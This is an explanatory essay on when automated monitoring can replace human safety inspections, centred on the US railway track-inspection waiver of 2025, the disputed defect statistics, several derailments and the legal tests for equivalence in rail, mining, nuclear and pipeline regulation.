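# When automated monitoring may replace human inspection: conditions, waivers, worker trust and the case of AI audits

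## What does it mean to replace an inspector with a monitor?

Many safety rules require a qualified person to inspect something, such as railway track or a lift, at fixed intervals. Instruments can record part of what that person looks for, and firms that own such instruments have begun asking regulators to let them send the person less often. On 5 December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), or FRA, which enforces US track safety rules, granted part of one such request. Where the rules require two visual inspections a week, a railway may now make one if it also runs measuring equipment over the track at least once a month.

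That permission is the most fully documented recent case, but the Long Island Rail Road, a commuter line, holds a similar one whose file dates from 1974. The same question now arises for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### Inspection, monitoring and audit

In a human inspection, a qualified person examines a thing or a place and judges whether it meets a rule. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Inspection* reproduces the definition from the international standard for inspection bodies, which also combines an examination with a finding on whether the item conforms. When the requirement is general, the finding rests on professional judgement. Judgement matters on a railway because the US limits mostly apply to one condition at a time. Under the scope clause of the track rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, a combination of conditions may require repair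 even when each is within its limit.

Automated monitoring means that instruments or software record a condition, continuously or at short intervals, and flag departures from a limit. The FDA, the US food regulator, defines monitoring as a planned sequence of observations or measurements that leaves an accurate record for later verification. A cook who writes down a temperature every two hours is monitoring in this sense, and an automated system does the cook's task. According to the Government of Alberta's *HACCP*, a guide for food processors, one reason to monitor is that a series of readings can show a drift towards the limit while there is still time to correct it.

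An audit examines how someone else carries out checks. Sassofia, an aviation training firm, describes a compliance audit as a systematic and independent comparison with a standard, using objective evidence. This industry description has no legal force, but it fits how people use the word "audit".

Suppose a rule requires the food in a restaurant fridge to stay below 5°C. An inspector who visits on Tuesday morning reads the thermometer, but also notices a torn door seal and raw chicken dripping on the salad. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, calls an inspection "a kind of photograph" of conformity at a given moment, so it doesn't show whether the fridge was cold enough on Sunday. A probe that records the temperature every five minutes would catch a compressor failure at three on Sunday morning, but it wouldn't detect the dripping chicken. Nobody exercises judgment when the probe takes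 a reading, because somebody has already chosen the limit. An auditor may come once a year and never open the fridge. She asks whether anyone has calibrated the probe, whether the log has gaps, and what the staff did when the compressor failed.

US railways already divide the work in roughly this way. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions*, employees whom the railway designates as qualified make the required track inspections. Federal inspectors look at track too, but the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) says in its manual for them that the purpose of their regular work is to evaluate how well the railway does its own inspections, partly from the railway's records, so they are largely auditors. When a monitor replaces a track inspector, the railway's employees do less of the inspecting, while the government continues its checks with a different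 kind of record to review.

### Four arrangements

"Replacing" an inspector can mean several things of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. Monitoring added to inspections. Every required visit still takes place, and the instruments run as well.
2. Fewer visits plus monitoring. People still go on a schedule, at longer intervals.
3. Monitoring with a person checking each alarm. Nobody goes on a schedule; somebody goes when the instrument flags a reading.
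4. Monitoring alone. Software compares the reading with the limit and sets off whatever follows, with no person in between.

Monitoring added to inspections is a supplement. The other three are substitutes, because each lets a firm drop visits that a rule would otherwise require.

Automated monitoring can be compulsory even when it only supplements human inspection. On faster main lines with concrete crossties, larger US railways must run automated inspections in addition to visual ones. The December 2025 permission combines monitoring with fewer visits, which the Federal Railroad Administration calls "partial substitution". It also includes the alarm check, since a qualified person must review the machine's readings and somebody must then verify each defect on the ground. The weekly visit still makes a large difference. If people went out only in answer to alarms, no one would see a fault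 that raised no alarm, and the people in charge might come to assume that no alarm means no fault (automation bias).

Official language blurs the line between supplementing human inspection and replacing it. The U.S. Department of Transportation wrote in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) that the new permission would let railways "complement" visual inspections with technology. Railways could already do that, and the new permission let them do fewer visual inspections.

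Permission to make fewer inspection visits does not always lead to fewer visits, either. Norfolk Southern, a large freight railway, became free to cut inspections on its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August 2026, according to the track workers' union. The company told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visits in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement. Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after 2 August. Because visits had continued as before, those two derailments don't show what happens when a railway cuts inspections.

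In its letter, the Federal Railroad Administration warned that data from a railway that keeps its full schedule of inspection visits cannot show that fewer visits would be safe. Earlier tests had already run into this problem. According to the agency's report to Congress (Federal Railroad Administration, 2023), six of the largest railways had run test programmes to find out whether adding machines could justify cutting visits, but several never went below the required number.

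### Why adding is free and dropping needs permission

The equipment at issue is a track geometry measurement system (TGMS), which rides on a rail vehicle and measures the position of the rails. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) defines track geometry as covering gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how straight they are), crosslevel (the difference in height between them) and profile (how level they are). Railways call this kind of work automated track inspection (ATI).

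US railways have never needed permission to add automated monitoring to human inspection. The federal track rules set minimum requirements, and railways may adopt stricter ones. The inspection rule, reprinted in Pocket Law's *Visual track inspections*, also provides that mechanical and electrical devices "may be used to supplement visual inspection". By October 2024, every large and mid-sized US railway was using some form of track geometry measurement system (TGMS), according to the Federal Railroad Administration. The agency was then proposing to require at least three TGMS runs a year on much of the network, and its research indicated that all the railways concerned were already doing that many or more.

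*AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections* (Stephens, 2025) explains that railways may use automated systems without limit but cannot cut the required visual inspections without a waiver. A waiver is a regulator's permission not to follow a rule as written, usually with conditions and for a limited time. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, asked to reduce the visits from two a week to two a month. FRA allowed one a week, for five years.

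The asymmetry is sensible. Adding a sensor leaves every existing protection in place, so at worst it normally wastes money, unless inspectors become less careful because they know it is there. Cancelling a visit removes a protection, and whoever cancels it saves money while train crews and people living beside the line bear part of the risk. The regulator can reasonably want to see the case for cancelling a visit before it happens.

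### Rules about methods and rules about results

Replacing an inspector with a monitor requires permission only because the inspection rule is prescriptive, meaning that it sets a method and often an interval. The rule for US rail track, for example, requires a designated person to inspect the track on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough for that person to see it. The vehicle may not exceed 5 miles an hour over crossings and turnouts (where trains can switch tracks). Inspections must take place twice a week, with at least one calendar day between them, on track in the middle speed classes and on slower main lines that carry passenger trains or heavy traffic.

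A performance rule sets a required result and lets the firm choose the method. Limits on track geometry are performance rules, since the gauge must stay within a set range however the railway achieves it. The same regulations also prescribe inspection schedules. The Federal Railroad Administration has explained that these schedules exist so that railways actually look for the conditions the limits forbid and repair them before they become dangerous.

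If the limits are what matter, a regulator could keep them and drop the inspection schedule. A railway could then replace inspectors with sensors without asking permission, and would answer for the outcome. A similar idea lies behind the complaint of the Association of American Railroads (2025), which objected that the inspection requirements had hardly changed since 1971 and asked for a framework based on data. But outsiders find it hard to check results. An official can tell from a dated record whether an inspection took place. It is much harder to establish whether ten thousand miles of track are within limits today, and sometimes the first sign that they were not is a derailment. Rules that prescribe a method are crude, but an agency with few staff can enforce them.

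A waiver combines the two types. The railway is excused from part of the method and in exchange must meet a measurable result, which in the 2025 case is a ceiling on the number of geometry defects per hundred miles. The regulator relies on equivalence, a demonstration that the alternative protects at least as well as the rule it replaces.

### How a check can fail

To compare a person with an instrument, we need to distinguish two ways of missing a defect. Defect coverage is the share of the kinds of defect that matter that a method can detect at all. Detection probability is the chance that one check finds a defect that is present and within the method's coverage. The fridge probe has a very high detection probability for warm air, but its coverage does not include dripping chicken.

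The main dispute on the railways is over coverage, though both sides agree that people inspect some things better than machines do. The Association of American Railroads concedes that people are better at assessing vegetation and at evaluating turnouts and frogs (a frog is the piece of track where one rail crosses another). The track workers' union says machines can detect 26% of track defects and only a human can detect the other 74%, according to a union publication quoted in the Altoona Mirror. The union is a party to the dispute, and it is unclear whether its figures count kinds of defect or individual defects. The two methods could give very different percentages if a few kinds account for most of the faults.

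Detection probability varies for people as well as for machines. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* and found that inspectors cite fewer violations as their day goes on. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that they cite 3.2% fewer with each further inspection, and 5.1% fewer when a visit threatens to run past the end of the shift. These effects are modest, and the figures cover only the violations inspectors write down, so some of the drop may come from tired inspectors letting violations pass that they had noticed. A thermometer is not subject to fatigue or leniency, though it can drift out of calibration.

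Repeating a check makes up for a low detection probability, but it doesn't help if the check cannot detect the fault at all. If one check finds a fault with probability p, and the checks are independent, then n checks find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector has a 10% chance of spotting a slight misalignment on any one visit, and that a geometry system has a 95% chance on each run. Eight visits over four weeks have a 57% chance of finding the misalignment. Replacing four of those visits with one machine run raises the chance to 97%. But if the fault is at a turnout, and the inspector is equally likely to spot it but the machine cannot detect it, the same change lowers the chance of finding it from 57% to 34%.

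How much this matters depends on p. If an inspector spots the turnout fault half the time, halving the visits lowers the chance of finding it within four weeks only from 99.6% to 94%, although on average it will take longer to find. According to Stephens, the railways also argue that a lighter schedule frees inspectors to concentrate on switches, crossings and rail joints, which would raise p where it is most needed. Whether it does depends on how a railway uses the hours it saves. The calculation also assumes that visits are independent, which is doubtful because the same inspector looking from the same seat will tend to miss the same things.

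Instruments also produce false alarms, flagging a defect where there is none. At a frog, where one rail crosses another, the gap in the rail can cause a sudden spike in the gauge reading. The Federal Railroad Administration gives this as an example of when a qualified person may look at the chart and strike out the reading. Each false alarm takes somebody's time, and a stricter setting on the instrument will usually catch more real faults but also raise more false alarms. People who can dismiss false alarms can also dismiss true ones, by mistake or because a repair would be inconvenient.

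### Who owns the instrument

That power usually belongs to the firm. Under the 2025 waiver, the railway runs the measuring equipment, and a person it has trained and qualified decides which readings are erroneous. The conflict of interest is not new, since the railway also paid the track inspector. Automation does change the record of the work, because an inspector's report contains only what the inspector chose to write, while a geometry system leaves a continuous plot of every measurement. An outsider could go through that plot afterwards if they can get access to it and nobody has altered it. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed that any change to the raw data carry a signature, the original value and a reason, citing both data errors and malfeasance.

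A regulator can also own an instrument. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) has contractors operate its own fleet of geometry vehicles, which surveyed 188,146 miles of track in the first eleven months of 2024. It may send them over lines under the waiver and compare its readings with the railway's. This is a back-check, an independent repeat measurement that tests whether a monitor's reports are true. It is possible because a second vehicle can measure the gauge of the same rails. The restaurant's fridge log cannot be back-checked, because an inspector who brings her own thermometer on Tuesday cannot measure Sunday night's temperature.

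## What do machines find that people miss, and what do people find that machines miss?

US railway track is a good place to compare people and machines, because inspectors and geometry vehicles check the same rails and the railways record what each finds. In the waiver dispute, the railways' trade body says machines find about 200 defects for every one that a person finds, while the track workers' union says people find nearly eight for every one that a machine finds. Most of the contradiction arises because the two sides count different things.

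### The railways' figures

The Association of American Railroads cited the 200-to-1 ratio in its petition for the waiver. According to *Trains*, a railway magazine, the ratio referred to track geometry defects in a pilot programme at BNSF, one of the largest US freight railways. The association's later fact sheet for the public, *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), leaves out the word "geometry" when it reports that machines in one test found "200 times more defects than visual inspections". Most readers would take that to include broken rails and rotten ties, which geometry systems do not check for.

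The ratio probably began as a percentage. *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* (Stephens, 2024) quotes BNSF telling the regulator that automated systems had found 99.5% of the geometry defects identified on its network in 2019. That leaves 0.5% for people, a ratio of 199 to 1. The match isn't perfect, since BNSF was describing its whole network and the petition referred to the pilot, but this is the simplest explanation I know of for the number.

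BNSF also gave the regulator raw counts. Its inspectors found 4,796 geometry defects over 39.2 million miles of inspection, while its geometry cars found 64,657 over 97% fewer miles. The cars found 13 times as many defects in total and roughly 450 times as many per mile (about 5.5 per 100 miles, compared with about 0.012 for the inspectors). The same company's records can therefore produce ratios of 13, 199 and 450, depending on the period and on whether one divides by distance.

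The other well-known industry figure is a per-mile rate. *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press story in The Hill, reports BNSF's results from two years of testing as 0.01 defects per 100 miles for manual inspection and 4.54 on the test section. The 0.01 is close to the rate calculated from BNSF's raw counts, so it may come from the same data. The 4.54 includes defects found by both the machines and the remaining visual inspections, so it doesn't measure the machines alone.

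Inspectors covered about 33 times as many miles as the geometry cars, largely by driving the same track repeatedly. If both had found the same number of defects, the cars would still have found about 33 times as many per mile. (The ratio of 450 is this 33 multiplied by the 13 from the raw counts.) A per-mile figure is a fair way to compare one pass of a car with one pass of an inspector, but a regulator can't use it to work out how many defects would go unfound if the railway cancelled half of the inspector's passes.

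Per-mile defect rates also fall when a railway tests more often. McBeth (2021), testifying to the North Dakota legislature for BNSF, reported that defects per 100 miles tested in the state had fallen from 12.33 to 2.32 while the machine-tested distance rose from 9,380 to 23,212 miles. The rate fell by 81%, but multiplying the rates by the miles gives about 1,157 defects at the start and 539 at the end, a fall of 53%. The track improved, but by less than the fall in the rate would imply. This matters for the 2025 waiver, which sets its ceilings in defects per 100 miles tested.

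### The union's figures

The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), which represents track inspectors, counted the defects that BNSF and Union Pacific, another large freight railway, reported for their first month under the waiver. According to its letter of 10 June 2026, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did*, people found about 3,573 defects and machines about 454, a ratio of 7.9 to 1.

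These are raw counts of every kind of defect, so the letter should not compare them directly with the railways' 200 to 1. The totals are also shaky. BMWED's website lists 2,560 defects found by people and 157 by machine on BNSF's southern territory, and about 610 and 90 on Union Pacific. Those add up to about 3,170 and 247, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. The union does not explain why these totals differ from the letter's, but people found far more defects than machines in both.

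The two railways had to file records before they could use the waiver, and these allow a better comparison. BMWED separated the geometry defects in those records from the rest. Geometry systems report only geometry defects, so the machine's count is the same in both rows for each railway.

| Records filed before the waiver began | Found by people | Found by machine |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF, all defects | 7,142 | 719 |
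| BNSF, geometry defects only | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, all defects | 645 | 35 |
| Union Pacific, geometry defects only | 16 | 35 |

Machines found 4.6 times as many track geometry defects as people on BNSF and 2.2 times as many on Union Pacific. Across all types of defect, people found 10 times as many as machines on BNSF and 18 times as many on Union Pacific. A union opposed to the waiver compiled these figures, but they still support the railways' claim that machines find more geometry defects. The unions don't dispute that claim. Stephens reports that BMWED told the regulator in 2021 that the cars found more defects, but argued that people cover a wider range of conditions.

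The machines' lead on geometry is far smaller than 200 to 1, though. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from different counting rules and how much from the number of machine runs in the period. On BNSF, people found more of the geometry defects called multiclass drops, where the track fails the limits for both its own speed class and the next class down. They found at least 42, and the machines found 10. Inspectors were on the track far more often, so they may have arrived first when something deteriorated quickly. On Union Pacific, the machines found 14.

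The union, BMWED, emphasizes cases in which an inspector found a defect after a machine had gone over the same track. Some of these may be real misses, but others may be defects the machine cannot detect or geometry faults that developed after the run. Telling them apart would require the machine's measurements at each spot, and the union complains that the railways filed summaries instead. Defect counts also give a loose bolt the same weight as a broken rail. And because the records contain repeat detections of the same defect, they have more entries than the track has defects.

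### What the 26 percent is a percentage of

The union's claim that machines can detect only 26% of defects is based on a count of kinds of defect. The figure comes from *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections*, a policy statement that the Transportation Trades Department (TTD), an umbrella body for transport unions, adopted in July 2025. It lists 23 kinds of defect for which federal rules require inspection. Six of these, or 26%, are geometry defects.

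The 27% that sometimes appears instead comes from Tony Cardwell, BMWED's president, who told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that inspectors learn to find 27 types of defect and that machines can detect "only about 27%" of them. SMART-TD (2025), a union whose members include train crews, recorded his statement in its filing against the waiver. Seven types out of 27 would be 26% and eight would be 30%, so his percentage is presumably rounded or quoted from memory, and the difference between the two figures doesn't matter here.

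By the union BMWED's own count, about 98% of the defects that people found on BNSF involved conditions that machines are not designed to detect, since only 156 of the 7,142 were geometry defects, which machines are designed to detect. On its website, the union understates this share as 74%. That figure is the share of kinds of defect, which gives a rare kind the same weight as a common one.

The railways' best reply is that the list of defect types leaves out symptoms. A geometry system cannot directly detect a rotten tie or shifting ballast (the crushed rock under the track), but a tie that no longer holds the rail lets it move, and the system measures that movement. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads told the Associated Press that the technology looks at "the ultimate performance" of the track. The association also says its equipment measures track under the weight of a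 train, which an inspector on foot cannot do. If this is right, the machines' coverage is well above 26%.

Measuring track geometry can't catch every hazard. A washout may leave no measurable trace until the ground gives way, and a fallen tree on the line has nothing to do with gauge. A cracked rail can sit in the correct position until it breaks. Even for defects in ties and fastenings, the method works only if the track moves measurably early enough for a machine to pass before a derailment.

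### What happens when visits are halved

The counts above describe what each method found. A regulator deciding whether to allow fewer visits also needs to know the chance that every check in a period misses a problem, which is (1 − p)ⁿ in the earlier notation.

The probabilities in this example are invented. An inspector catches a loose fastening 30% of the time on one visit, and a geometry system never catches it. The inspector catches a geometry fault 5% of the time on one visit, and the system catches it 95% of the time on one run. Each cell gives the chance that the fault is still unfound after four weeks.

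| | Eight visits | Eight visits and one machine run | Four visits and one machine run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose fastening | 6% | 6% | 24% |
| Geometry fault | 66% | 3% | 4% |

Going from eight visits to four visits and one machine run cuts the chance of missing the geometry fault from 66% to 4%, but quadruples the chance of missing the loose fastening. With these numbers, the new arrangement misses fewer faults overall only if geometry faults make up more than about 23% of all the faults on the track. The unions' figure of 26% is just above that threshold, but it is a share of the kinds of fault, not of the number of faults. Geometry defects were about 11% of all the defects that people and machines recorded on BNSF before the waiver, which is below the threshold, although that count leaves out whatever both methods missed. The comparison also treats all faults as equally dangerous, which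 they aren't.

The same calculation applies to the railways' argument about symptoms. If a machine run catches some loose fastenings because the rail has begun to shift, it would have to catch 76% of them to make up for the four cancelled visits. Alternatively, inspectors with fewer routine miles might look harder. Four visits are as good as eight if the chance of catching the fastening on each visit rises from 30% to 51%. Norfolk Southern told the regulator that something like this happened in its own 18-month test, with improvements in areas the machines cannot check because inspectors had more time for them.

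The middle column of the table is awkward for the railways because the inspection schedule it shows needs no waiver. If a line already gets a monthly automated run, the waiver doesn't change the automated inspection, and cancelling four visits raises the chance of missing either fault. The waiver can improve detection only if it leads to runs that would not otherwise happen or changes how inspectors spend their time. A federal appeals court recognised this in 2024, when it ordered the regulator to let BNSF expand its programme. Stephens reports that the judges valued the waiver because it would allow a comparison of automated inspection with a full schedule of visits and with a reduced one.

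The calculation also assumes that the fault is there from the first day, but some faults appear later. In December 2025 a train carrying iron ore derailed in northern Quebec on track where an inspection three days earlier had found no defects. According to Global News' *Federal agency links Quebec train derailment in December to temperature swings*, Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not establish the exact cause but thought a rail had probably broken under sharp temperature changes after a train with a damaged wheel passed over it. The line had 47 broken-rail incidents in 2025, more than half of them in January and December.

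For a fault that becomes dangerous within three days of appearing, how often inspections happen matters more than how accurate they are. Twice-weekly visits fall within those three days about 86% of the time, weekly visits 43%, and a monthly machine run 10%. Inspectors may still miss the fault when they visit in time, but even a perfectly accurate monthly run would catch only about 10% of such faults before they became dangerous.

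### How reliable is the eye?

BNSF's counts allow a rough check on the invented 5% chance that an inspector spots a defect on one visit. People found 7% of the geometry defects detected in the period the company described, although they covered 33 times the distance that geometry cars did. The cars sometimes found defects before an inspector could, so the 7% understates what people can detect by an unknown amount. Still, 5% seems high for a small misalignment seen from a moving truck.

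An inspector's chance of catching a fault that is visible in principle depends heavily on working conditions. The food inspectors' citations fell only modestly with each further visit in a day, but track inspectors can have much heavier workloads. In the worst recent example, Amtrak's Empire Builder, a long-distance passenger train, derailed on BNSF track at Joplin, Montana, on 25 September 2021, killing three people and injuring 49 others. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* describes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents.

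An inspector had driven over the site twice that week and noted concerns about the section, but he did not get out of his vehicle. He made the second pass two days before the derailment, on a day when he worked 16 hours and inspected 127 miles of track, an average of eight miles an hour with no breaks. The NTSB blamed worn rail and other track defects and thought a walk along the track would probably have revealed them, but nobody had reported walking it for nearly a year.

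Unions cite Joplin against the waiver. TTD quotes the NTSB, which wrote in its report that automated inspections miss hazards people can detect and should not supplant an inspector physically examining the track. I think Joplin supports the unions' argument less than they allow, because the twice-weekly visits took place and the defects remained. More drives of the same kind would have added little. The railways' promise to free inspectors for slower, closer work is meant to address this failure.

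The promise holds only if the railway keeps its inspectors. Christie Lee, who has inspected track for BNSF for two decades, told the investigation's reporters that automation had brought fewer inspectors and heavier workloads. Her territory used to have three inspectors for about 70 miles, and now has two for more than 90. That is one person's account of one territory, but it works out to nearly twice the distance per inspector, and a heavier workload doesn't make people better at spotting defects.

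A culvert in North Dakota failed in a similar way when it collapsed under a Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC) freight train near Bordulac in July 2024. Derailed cars spilled anhydrous ammonia and methanol, and the methanol caught fire. According to WTOP News' *NTSB says fiery 2024 North Dakota derailment proves the need to replace* (2026), the NTSB concluded that inspectors had examined the culvert often enough but not thoroughly enough to identify the risk. A rule that sets only how often to inspect cannot prevent this, because a railway can comply fully and still miss the risk.

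### Faults that neither method caught

Visual inspection cannot reliably determine how much holding strength a rail screw has left, according to Metrolinx, the public agency responsible for GO Transit. It reached this conclusion after a GO commuter train derailed just outside Toronto's Union Station on 2 February 2026. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) summarises the findings, which Metrolinx published that September. Across nine consecutive timber ties, the screws that hold the rail in place were loose, missing or degraded, and the rail had shifted by about 3.5 cm.

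If a defective screw looks sound, an inspector's chance of catching it on any one visit may be close to zero, so the number of visits hardly matters. With a 2% chance per visit, the screw would go unfound 85% of the time after eight visits and 92% after four. The derailment therefore supports the railways' case that some failures need an instrument to detect. It also partly supports their argument about symptoms, because a rail that has moved 3.5 cm is a geometry fault. But Metrolinx tested geometry only once a year, and the train derailed before the next test was due. The agency faulted that interval too.

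Metrolinx's conclusion about the limits of visual inspection deserves some caution, since the agency was reporting on its own inspections. An inspector who knew its new standard and was looking at the fastenings could have noticed both the missing screw and that the site had two screws in a plate where the standard called for four.

The derailment near Fort Steele, British Columbia, shows a different gap, because the rail cracked in a place that nobody routinely inspected. Twelve cars of a CPKC train left the track there on 29 November 2025. One punctured tank car released up to 57,000 litres of liquefied petroleum gas, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. train derailment, gas leak set off by undetected rail fracture* (2026). The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's report, published on 3 December 2026, traced the accident to a fatigue crack in that part of the rail, on a curve, as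 NetNewsLedger's *Rail fracture behind B.C. gas train derailment exposes inspection gap* (2026) recounts. The board suggested that more attention to that area could help, particularly where traffic is heavy. It could only suggest this because its *Rail transportation safety investigation R25V0149* classes the case as a limited investigation, which produces no formal findings or recommendations.

The inspector would have missed the crack even if he had checked the curve twice as often, because he did not look where it was. A geometry system would probably have missed it too, because the rail stays in position until it breaks. CPKC had an automated system for detecting broken rails, and the board described its limitations. HeadTopics' *Transportation Safety Board Identifies Rail Fracture as Cause of CPKC Derailment*, a digest of the Canadian Press story and so a weak source, reports that the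 system found 17 of 20 broken rails in the previous year. That is 85%, but with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Such a system detects rails that have already broken, not cracks that are still growing, and it protects the next train only if there is time to stop it.

Ultrasonic testing does look for cracks inside the rail, by sending sound pulses into it. After a Canadian National freight train derailed in New Brunswick, the Transportation Safety Board concluded that fine cracking on the rail's surface had probably made the ultrasonic results less reliable, according to Trains' *Broken rail led to CN derailment in New Brunswick*. The rail had been tested and was of a kind the instrument could normally test. But no rule requires anyone to report surface damage that interferes with the reading, so a railway can have a clean test record for a rail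 that its equipment could not properly examine.

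## What must a regulator be shown before it accepts the substitute?

Inspectors and machines both miss faults, so a regulator can't sensibly insist that a monitor catch everything. It has to decide whether the monitor with fewer inspections would protect people as well as the existing rule does, and how much evidence it needs beforehand. In US law, this test varies by industry. The railway version is one of the vaguer ones, and from 2018 to 2025 the railways, their unions, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) and two federal appeals courts argued over what would meet it.

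### Five legal tests

Under *General authority*, the waiver section of the U.S. railway safety statute, the FRA may waive a track rule if the waiver is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety". Congress defined neither phrase. The agency must publish each request, release any supporting data that isn't confidential, take public comments and, if it grants the waiver, publish its reasons. Under *Waivers*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, the FRA's Railroad Safety Board has nine months to decide, and anyone may then petition for reconsideration.

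The Federal Railroad Administration (2022) reminds railways in its guidance that the applicant has to prove its case. The rules leave open what counts as proof. *Content of rulemaking and waiver petitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a petition about a safety rule to contain "relevant safety data" but doesn't specify what kind or how much.

Mine operators face a stricter test. The *Federal Mine Safety & Health Act of 1977* (MSHA, 1977) lets the Secretary of Labor modify a standard for a particular mine if an alternative method will "at all times guarantee no less than the same measure of protection". The current regulation keeps that wording (J. J. Keller, 2025).

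The December 2025 railway waiver might well fail the mine test. In the previous section's invented example, replacing four visits with one machine run made a geometry fault far less likely to be missed, but a loose fastening four times as likely. If "the same measure of protection" applies to each hazard separately, the application fails because of the loose fastening. If it applies to all hazards together, the application could pass, but someone would have to decide how many extra geometry faults found make up for one loose fastening missed.

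The mine statute also allows a modification where the standard itself makes miners less safe. Railways similarly argue that inspectors get hurt on the track, but the railway statute has no separate ground for this argument, so it has to count as part of the public interest or railroad safety.

Nuclear plants have a comparable second ground. Under U.S. regulation 10 CFR 50.55a(z), a plant may use an alternative to a required inspection if it shows that the alternative provides "an acceptable level of quality and safety". It may instead show that complying would cause hardship without a compensating gain in quality and safety, in which case it doesn't have to show that the alternative is as good as the original inspection. The radiation dose workers would receive while reaching a weld can be such a hardship.

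For pipelines, section 60118 of title 49 of the US Code allows waivers, known as special permits, that are "not inconsistent with pipeline safety". Congress used almost the same wording in the railway statute, but only for emergency waivers, which last at most 60 days. This suggests that Congress meant ordinary railway waivers to meet a somewhat higher standard than emergency ones, though the difference in wording is too slight to settle many cases.

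The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came closest to defining equivalence numerically. Its 2024 rule for oil and gas sites, section 60.5398b of title 40, lets operators replace some ground surveys for methane leaks with approved technology, such as sensors on aircraft. The less often an operator surveys, the smaller the leaks its method must reliably detect. Once the EPA approves a method, other operators can use it within the terms of the approval, whereas a railway waiver excuses only particular railways on particular lines.

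| Route | Test | Who carries the burden | Who is heard | Expiry | Review by courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway waiver | In the public interest and consistent with railroad safety | Petitioner | The public, through written comments; the statute also provides for oral presentation | Set in each waiver; the agency must consider a permanent rule after six years | Federal appeals court |
| Mine petition | At least the same protection at all times, or the standard itself reduces safety | Petitioner | Operator, miners' representative and other interested parties, with a hearing on request | No fixed term; revocable if the facts change | Only after a final decision by the Assistant Secretary of Labor |
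| Pipeline special permit | Not inconsistent with pipeline safety | Applicant | The public, with an opportunity for a hearing | Set in each permit | Federal appeals court |
| Nuclear alternative | Acceptable quality and safety, or hardship without a compensating gain | Plant operator | No public comment step in the paragraph | Set in each authorisation | No route in the paragraph itself; general law applies |
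| Methane detection method | Detects leaks of a set size at a set frequency | Applicant, which may be the technology's maker | No public comment step for each method | No fixed term | Federal appeals court, under the Clean Air Act |

The procedures matter as much as the tests, because they determine which rule applies during a dispute. *Filing of petition; service*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a mine operator to serve its petition on a representative of the miners, and that representative becomes a party to the case. Under the eCFR's *Effect of Initial Decision*, a decision to grant the petition normally has no effect during an appeal within the Department of Labor, so miners who appeal keep the original standard. A railway waiver, by contrast, can take effect at once, and to stop it opponents must persuade the FRA to reconsider or a court to intervene.

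The consequences of delay also differ. If the EPA takes more than 270 days to decide on a methane application, the method receives conditional approval. The FRA's nine-month limit has no such default, so if the agency ignores a petition, the existing inspection schedule stays in force.

### Trials, models and accident records

An applicant can support a claim of equivalence with a side-by-side trial, a model or a record of outcomes such as accidents. Each has weaknesses, and the railway dispute involved all three.

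In a side-by-side trial, a person and a machine check the same track at about the same time. Matching their findings fault by fault gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the machine finds 100 faults and the inspector finds 40, including 20 of the machine's 100. This suggests that the inspector detects about 20% of faults, so there are about 200 in total, since he found 40. Together they found 120, so both missed about 80.

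This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. If both tend to catch large faults and miss small ones, their findings overlap more than they would if the methods were independent, and the true number of missed faults is higher than 80. The calculation also fails for faults that one method can't detect at all, and it leaves out faults that neither method covers. Even the simple version is impossible if a railway files summaries instead of individual findings.

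To show what happens when there are fewer inspection visits, a railway also has to cancel some during the trial, preferably on lines that closely resemble others where it keeps them. But railways usually choose the lines and may choose their best ones. Managers may also maintain track more carefully when they know a regulator is studying it.

A regulator can test a substitute in a model without putting anyone at risk. The calculations in the previous section were a simple model, and the EPA used computer simulations of leaks and surveys to set its methane thresholds. But the result depends on inputs that somebody has to choose. Suppose a site has one leak of 50 kilograms an hour and nine of 2 kilograms an hour, and an aircraft can detect only leaks above 10 kilograms an hour. The aircraft finds one leak in ten but 74% of the escaping gas, which looks like a good substitute for a slow ground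 survey. If the largest leak were only 8 kilograms an hour, the aircraft would find nothing. So the case for the aircraft depends on how large the leaks are, which is hard to know without the surveys it would replace.

Regulators ultimately want to prevent accidents, but accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a waiver has changed safety. Suppose the lines under a waiver normally have four track-caused derailments a year, and have four again in the first year. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one a year to about ten. After five years and 20 derailments, it would run from about 2.4 to 6.2 a year, so the rate could have fallen by nearly 40% or risen by more than 50%. At four derailments a year, it would take about 19 years to rule out a rise of a quarter. Weather, traffic and spending on track would also change over those years, and fatal derailments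 are much rarer than others.

Railways therefore cite the number of defects per hundred miles, since defects are more common. Changes in a defect rate show up within months, but on the railways the machine that replaces the visit also supplies the measurement. A falling rate of geometry defects suggests that track geometry is improving, but the rate would not change if loose bolts went unfound for longer, unless they got bad enough for the rail to move.

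### The test programmes

To get direct evidence, the FRA approved a BNSF test in September 2018 on 1,348 miles of track in the Powder River territory of Nebraska and Wyoming. It also approved programmes at other large railways. In each of the BNSF test's four phases, the railway made fewer manual inspections and relied more on machines and targeted visits to problem areas. It could proceed only by meeting a tighter safety benchmark.

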